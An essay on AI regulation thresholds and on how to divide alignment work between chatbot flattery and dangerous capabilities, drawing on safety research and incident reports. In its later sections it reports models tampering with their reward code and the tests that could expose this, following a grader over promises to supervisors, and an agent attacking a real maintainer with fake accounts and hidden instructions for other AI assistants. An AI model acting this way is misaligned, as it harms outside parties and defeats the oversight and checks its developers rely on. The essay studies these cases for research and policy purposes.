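The Code of Practice may have more force than the companies' own policies. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and to release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This includes OpenAI, whose own framework no longer covers persuasion. The weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission can now investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

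### A small popular model and a powerful secret one

A threshold in users and a threshold in computing power would often pick out different models. A common estimate of the computing power used in pre-training is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the EU's compute threshold. Training one with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^26, or 18 times the threshold. The table compares three invented models, with the user threshold set at 5 million people in the EU.

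| Model | Training operations | EU monthly users | Over 10^25 operations? | Over 5 million users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in a popular free chatbot | 7.2 × 10^23 | 40 million | No | Yes |
| Powerful model used only inside a company | 1.8 × 10^26 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Small model in a niche companion app | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30,000 | No | No |

The computing threshold doesn't cover a small, popular model, even though such a model could influence a lot of people. The UK experiments showed that small models can be very persuasive after extra training, and a company that offers a free chatbot has a good reason to choose a small model because it is cheap to run.

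The user threshold misses powerful models that are kept secret, which could be far more dangerous. A model that can break into other companies' computers could do harm even if the public never uses it. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still cover such a model, which would be impossible if the law depended only on users.

Neither threshold covers the companion app, which might make many of its 30,000 users dependent on it, but a law like California's would. Lowering the user threshold to 30,000 would also cover the app, but so many other products would then qualify that regulators couldn't examine them all.

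A company can also calculate a model's training operations in advance, so a regulator can ask for tests before release, but the company can't count users until afterward. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week, so a monthly report would have arrived too late to help.

A regulator could avoid this delay by using the existing product's reach to predict the update's reach. OpenAI knew the new version would become the default model in a hugely popular chatbot, even though it didn't know exactly how people would react. A rule could require tests for flattery, dependence and political slant before any such update, regardless of how much computing power the new model took to train.

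## How should alignment work be divided between reach and capability?

Requiring tests for flattery before every big update takes up the time of people who could be testing for something else. Alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend and as their users' interests require, involves the same tradeoff. A researcher who spends a year on flattery can't spend that year finding out why a capable model breaks into computers.

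### What one more team would achieve

Alignment effort should go where it would prevent the most harm, which may not be the biggest problem. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 25 million people, each 40 years early, for a total loss of a billion healthy years of life. If it has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the expected loss is 10 million healthy years a year. Suppose also that a chatbot's flattery takes 0.05 healthy years (about 18 days) from each of 100,000 people annually, or 5,000 healthy years in total. The catastrophe is 2,000 times as big. But if nobody had any idea how to prevent it, another team working on it would save no one, whereas a team that halved the harm from flattery would save 2,500 healthy years every year.

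So the useful comparison is between what an extra team would achieve on each problem:

*value of the work = (expected harm without the work − expected harm with it) / effort*

If the company was going to make the same change six months later anyway, the team saves only 1,250 healthy years. A fix with a 40% chance of working is worth 40% as much as one that is certain to work. Harm also counts for less when it can be reversed, and someone who falls out with her sister can usually make up with her later.

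To match the 2,500 healthy years, the same effort spent on the catastrophe would have to cut its yearly probability by:

*2,500 / 1,000,000,000 = 2.5 in a million*

If flattery harmed 10 million people a year instead of 100,000, halving the harm would save 250,000 healthy years and the break-even would rise to 250 in a million. A worse catastrophe would lower the break-even. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, and they had an average of 40 healthy years left, the loss would be 320 billion healthy years. The break-even would then be about 0.008 in a million if flattery harmed 100,000 people a year, and 0.8 in a million if it harmed 10 million. These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later.

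The best choice also changes as more people work on a problem, because they usually find the easiest fixes first. Suppose flattery harms 100,000 people and each team working on it halves the remaining harm, so the first team saves 2,500 healthy years, the second 1,250 and the third 625. Each team working on the catastrophe cuts its probability by one in a million, which saves 1,000 healthy years. Two teams should then work on flattery and the rest on the catastrophe. If flattery harmed 10 million people, eight teams should work on it. But if it harmed 100,000 and each team could cut the probability of catastrophe by three in a million, every team should work on the catastrophe.

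### Numbers nobody has measured

Researchers can't yet replace these invented numbers with real ones. The Claude study counted conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, not healthy years lost. The three-week trial found that flattery slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts or how to convert it into healthy years. An average loss of 0.005 or 0.5 years would be about as easy to defend as 0.05, and would move the break-even to 0.25 or 25 in a million, respectively.

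The effect of work to prevent catastrophes is even harder to measure. A company can find out within months whether an update changed how often people see their friends, but nobody can observe the yearly probability of a catastrophe falling from 1% to 0.99975%.

Whether a team could achieve that fall also depends on how large the danger is. If the danger is 1% a year, 2.5 in a million is 1/4,000 of it, which a good team might plausibly remove. If the danger is 1 in 100,000 a year, the team would have to remove a quarter of it. A break-even of 250 in a million would then be 25 times the whole danger, so no amount of work could reach it. Two people who agree on everything about flattery can therefore still choose opposite careers, because one thinks a catastrophe is a thousand times as likely as the other does.

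### The case for putting capability first

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, that those agents may pursue aims no human supervisor shares, and that humanity may not survive.

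If this is right, the most important difference between the two kinds of harm is that one may be permanent. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days and added tests for flattery. Nobody could do the same after an extinction, so researchers would have to solve the problem beforehand. Work on a permanent harm is also harder to postpone. In the example, delaying the work on flattery by a year would lose 2,500 healthy years, but if work on a catastrophe were delayed, it could be too late to prevent one.

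Journalists, California's companion chatbot law and the EU's rules already put pressure on chatbot companies, so an extra researcher working on chatbots may add less than the amount of harm suggests.

However, this pressure mostly acts on harms that make headlines. Nobody can sue because a chatbot made them slightly less likely to call a relative, and a slant of one percentage point has no obvious victim. Benton also argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. That is a good reason for outsiders to work on dangerous capabilities, but a company that fears losing users to a more flattering rival has the same reason to neglect work on reducing flattery.

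Researchers also get some chances to learn from capable models before a catastrophe. Benton mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models deceived people on the internet. Researchers can study these warnings, but it's less clear that the lessons will still apply to much more capable models.

### The case for putting reach first

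The main premise for putting reach first is that it is already causing harm. Röttger and colleagues hold this view, though they don't say reach should come first. One of their examples is a popular model that gives misleading answers about climate change. An organisation could start testing for that now, without first settling whether AI will ever threaten humanity.

Researchers can also tell whether this work is succeeding. For example, clinicians found that OpenAI's updated GPT-5 handled difficult conversations better than GPT-4o. A team that gets results like these within months can drop a bad idea and try another, whereas a team working to prevent catastrophes may never learn whether it helped.

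The other main argument is that users reward behavior that harms them, as the ratings in the Claude study suggest, so the market won't fix it. Anthropic's summary of that study stresses that people in the risky conversations took an active part, asking the chatbot what to do and usually accepting its answers with little resistance. Anthropic's safeguards mostly check one exchange at a time, so they could miss someone who hands over a few more decisions each week. Anthropic suggests studying each user's behavior across conversations instead, which seems fairly neglected.

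That finding also makes the problem look harder. Anthropic thinks reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because people would still ask chatbots to make decisions for them. It recommends teaching users to recognise when they do this. If much of the harm starts with users, a team that changes only the model might reduce the harm by a fifth instead of a half, and the break-even would fall from 2.5 in a million to 1 in a million.

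Easy measurement can also mislead people about what matters. Researchers may choose to study flattery because it produces clear results, even if the harm they are sure of is small and an uncertain project on dangerous models would do more good on average.

Neither case justifies putting everyone on one problem. The two kinds of work partly need different people. A psychologist who can measure loneliness may achieve little in cybersecurity, and an engineer who studies why models attack computers may be wasted on surveys. Companies with hundreds of millions of users should pay for long comparisons between old and new versions themselves, because they have the users and the cost is small compared with their revenue. If a catastrophe is anywhere near as likely as Benton fears, it makes sense for most independent alignment specialists to work on capable models. The rest could focus on slow harms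 such as dependence and drift, which lawsuits and newspapers are least likely to address.

### Does research on flattery help with worse behaviour?

The choice matters less if the same research helps with both. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating. In the easiest task it only had to agree with a user's political views, and in a later one it could mark unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

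The model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 1 in 730, although it had never done so in training. In seven of those cases it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A version trained only to be helpful never edited its reward code in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers trained the first model not to flatter, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

This suggests that flattery and more serious cheating can have a common cause. But the researchers designed the tasks to lead step by step from one to the other, and the most serious cheating was still rare. The models are also old now.

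A newer study looks for the common cause itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, seems to reward. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as both want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

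1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.
2. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and finishing the job.
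3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The experiments used unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more likely to choose what the grader was said to reward on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use.

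The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because models assume that people agree with each other. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style.

OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They note that a model might follow rough rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble those it was trained on. So a chatbot that no longer flatters people could still cheat when it writes software.

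The study makes it likely that some of what we learn about flattery also applies to worse behaviour. In both cases, a score rewards something slightly different from what the developer intended, and training widens the difference. Specific fixes may not carry over. If a company tells its raters to mark down flattery, a model that follows the grader could learn that this grader dislikes flattery, and keep flattering users wherever it doesn't expect a check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes about its grader.

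Methods seem to carry over best. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computers. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The study of distorted beliefs also filtered conversations in two stages, so an improvement to one search could help the other. Researchers could also use the invented documents to test whether a chatbot flatters because it believes users want flattery or because it believes the grader rewards it.

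### When limited ability is the main safeguard

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its models probably don't have strong covert capabilities. It also considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from its own. If it is right about where the harm would come from, the danger may be greatest where a model has the fewest users, and counting users would make that danger look negligible.

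In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

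This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

A model that is safe because it can't do much gives no assurance that its successor will be safe. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This strengthens the case for starting work on capable models early.

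A test in July 2026 gives a more direct reason for concern. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

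In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Nobody came to real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It often called the maintainer simulated, but for bad reasons. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI assistants in the project and concluded that an AI must be running the project, although human programmers use such files too.

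In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by recreating the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the summary that the model used as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

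Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, showed more signs of suspecting that its alignment was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

The conditions were unusual, because ordinary customers don't get open internet access for a hacking task with the safety filters off. The follow-up experiments were also simulations, in which it was true that no real person was at risk, but the original attack took place on the real internet. METR's reassurance depends mainly on what the models can't do, and Mythos 5 could evidently attempt such an attack.

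The incident also shows that a capable model can be dangerous with very little reach. Mythos 5 had one user and 43 runs, whereas 43 conversations with a flattering chatbot would probably do no lasting harm to anyone. Auditors can't find out what either kind of model will do by asking it, so they shouldn't trust a chatbot that says flattery is wrong until they have seen how it responds to a real quarrel.

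### Many small losses and a few grave ones

Adding up healthy years assumes that enough small losses can outweigh a few grave ones, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because we have to be able to justify our choice to each person individually. No viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as an hour of Jones's pain, and the viewers can't add their complaints together to outweigh his.

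On Scanlon's view, preventing one death may take priority over sparing any number of people an hour lost to a flattering chatbot. He does think the number of people affected counts when the harms are about equally serious, so saving a thousand people from death is better than saving one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a reason to take tiny effects seriously in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one button makes, but all of them end up in agony. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot by pointing out that no single conversation does noticeable harm.

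But the small effects in Parfit's example all add up within each victim. Something similar may have happened to Lena if hundreds of pleasant evenings with a chatbot led her to lose all her friends. Parfit's example doesn't settle whether 100,000 people each losing 18 days matters more than a few people dying.

The average of 18 days could also hide grave losses. Of the 5,000 healthy years lost each year, 4,000 could come from 100 people who die 40 years early. The other 99,900 people would then lose less than four days each. Scanlon's view would give the 100 deaths as much weight as deaths from any other cause, so it doesn't imply that harm from reach is unimportant.

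Comparing people one at a time favours preventing the catastrophe if we look at its eventual victims, but fixing the chatbot if we look at everyone's prospects beforehand. Someone who has lost 40 years to a catastrophe has a much stronger complaint than someone who lost 18 days to a chatbot. But beforehand, nobody knows who the victims will be. Cutting the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 in a million gives each of the eight billion people alive about ten seconds of healthy life on average. Halving the harm from flattery saves the same total, but among only 1.2 billion users, so each gains about a minute.

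Auditors don't have to resolve this disagreement. They should report deaths and other grave harms separately from small ones, instead of adding everything into one total, so that people who reject such totals can still use the results.

### Counting the benefits

The comparison so far has left out the benefits of chatbots. Anthropic believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, which is plausible, but its study didn't measure the benefits.

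Suppose 1.2 billion users gain an average of 0.0001 healthy years each per year (about 53 minutes), perhaps because the chatbot persuades a few of them to see a doctor in time. That comes to 120,000 healthy years, or 24 times the harm from flattery in the example. The company may still have reason to reduce the flattery. A fix that halves the harm and keeps all the benefits saves 2,500 healthy years. But if the fix also makes the chatbot so cautious that the benefits fall by 5%, users lose 6,000 healthy years, and the fix does more harm than good.

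A filter that stops a capable model from helping criminals break into computers may also stop it from helping a hospital find its own security flaws.

Users' ratings are a poor measure of both the benefits and the harms. A randomised holdout that tracked health and friendships would show both. But a large total benefit might still not justify a grave harm. On Scanlon's view, a company can't justify a death to the person's family by saying that the chatbot saved millions of other people a few minutes each.

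### Which audit each model needs first

Auditors with limited time can start with the harm each model is most able to do. A capable model needs testing for dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on it, even if it will also be popular, because it could do permanent damage. For a weaker model with a huge audience, slow harms to ordinary users are the bigger worry. A weak model with few users can still do grave harm to the people who depend on it.

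A model can also change categories without any new training. A companion app can become popular in a week, and a company can give an existing model internet access. Auditors should therefore reconsider the order whenever a model's audience or access changes.

| Invented model | Capability | Reach | First audit | Next audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful default model in a popular chatbot | High | High | Before release, long tasks in a sealed environment to see whether it attacks people or systems without permission | Tests for flattery and slant, then a gradual release with a long comparison group |
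| Powerful model used only inside a company | High | Low | The same sealed tests, before staff give it real work | A check of whether the company's monitoring would catch it misbehaving |
| Small model in a popular free chatbot | Low | High | Before release, tests for flattery, dependence and political slant in the app itself | A six-month comparison with users who keep the old version |
| Small model in a niche companion app | Low | Low | Clinicians' review of long simulated conversations with suicidal, delusional or isolated users | A survey of whether users still see their friends |
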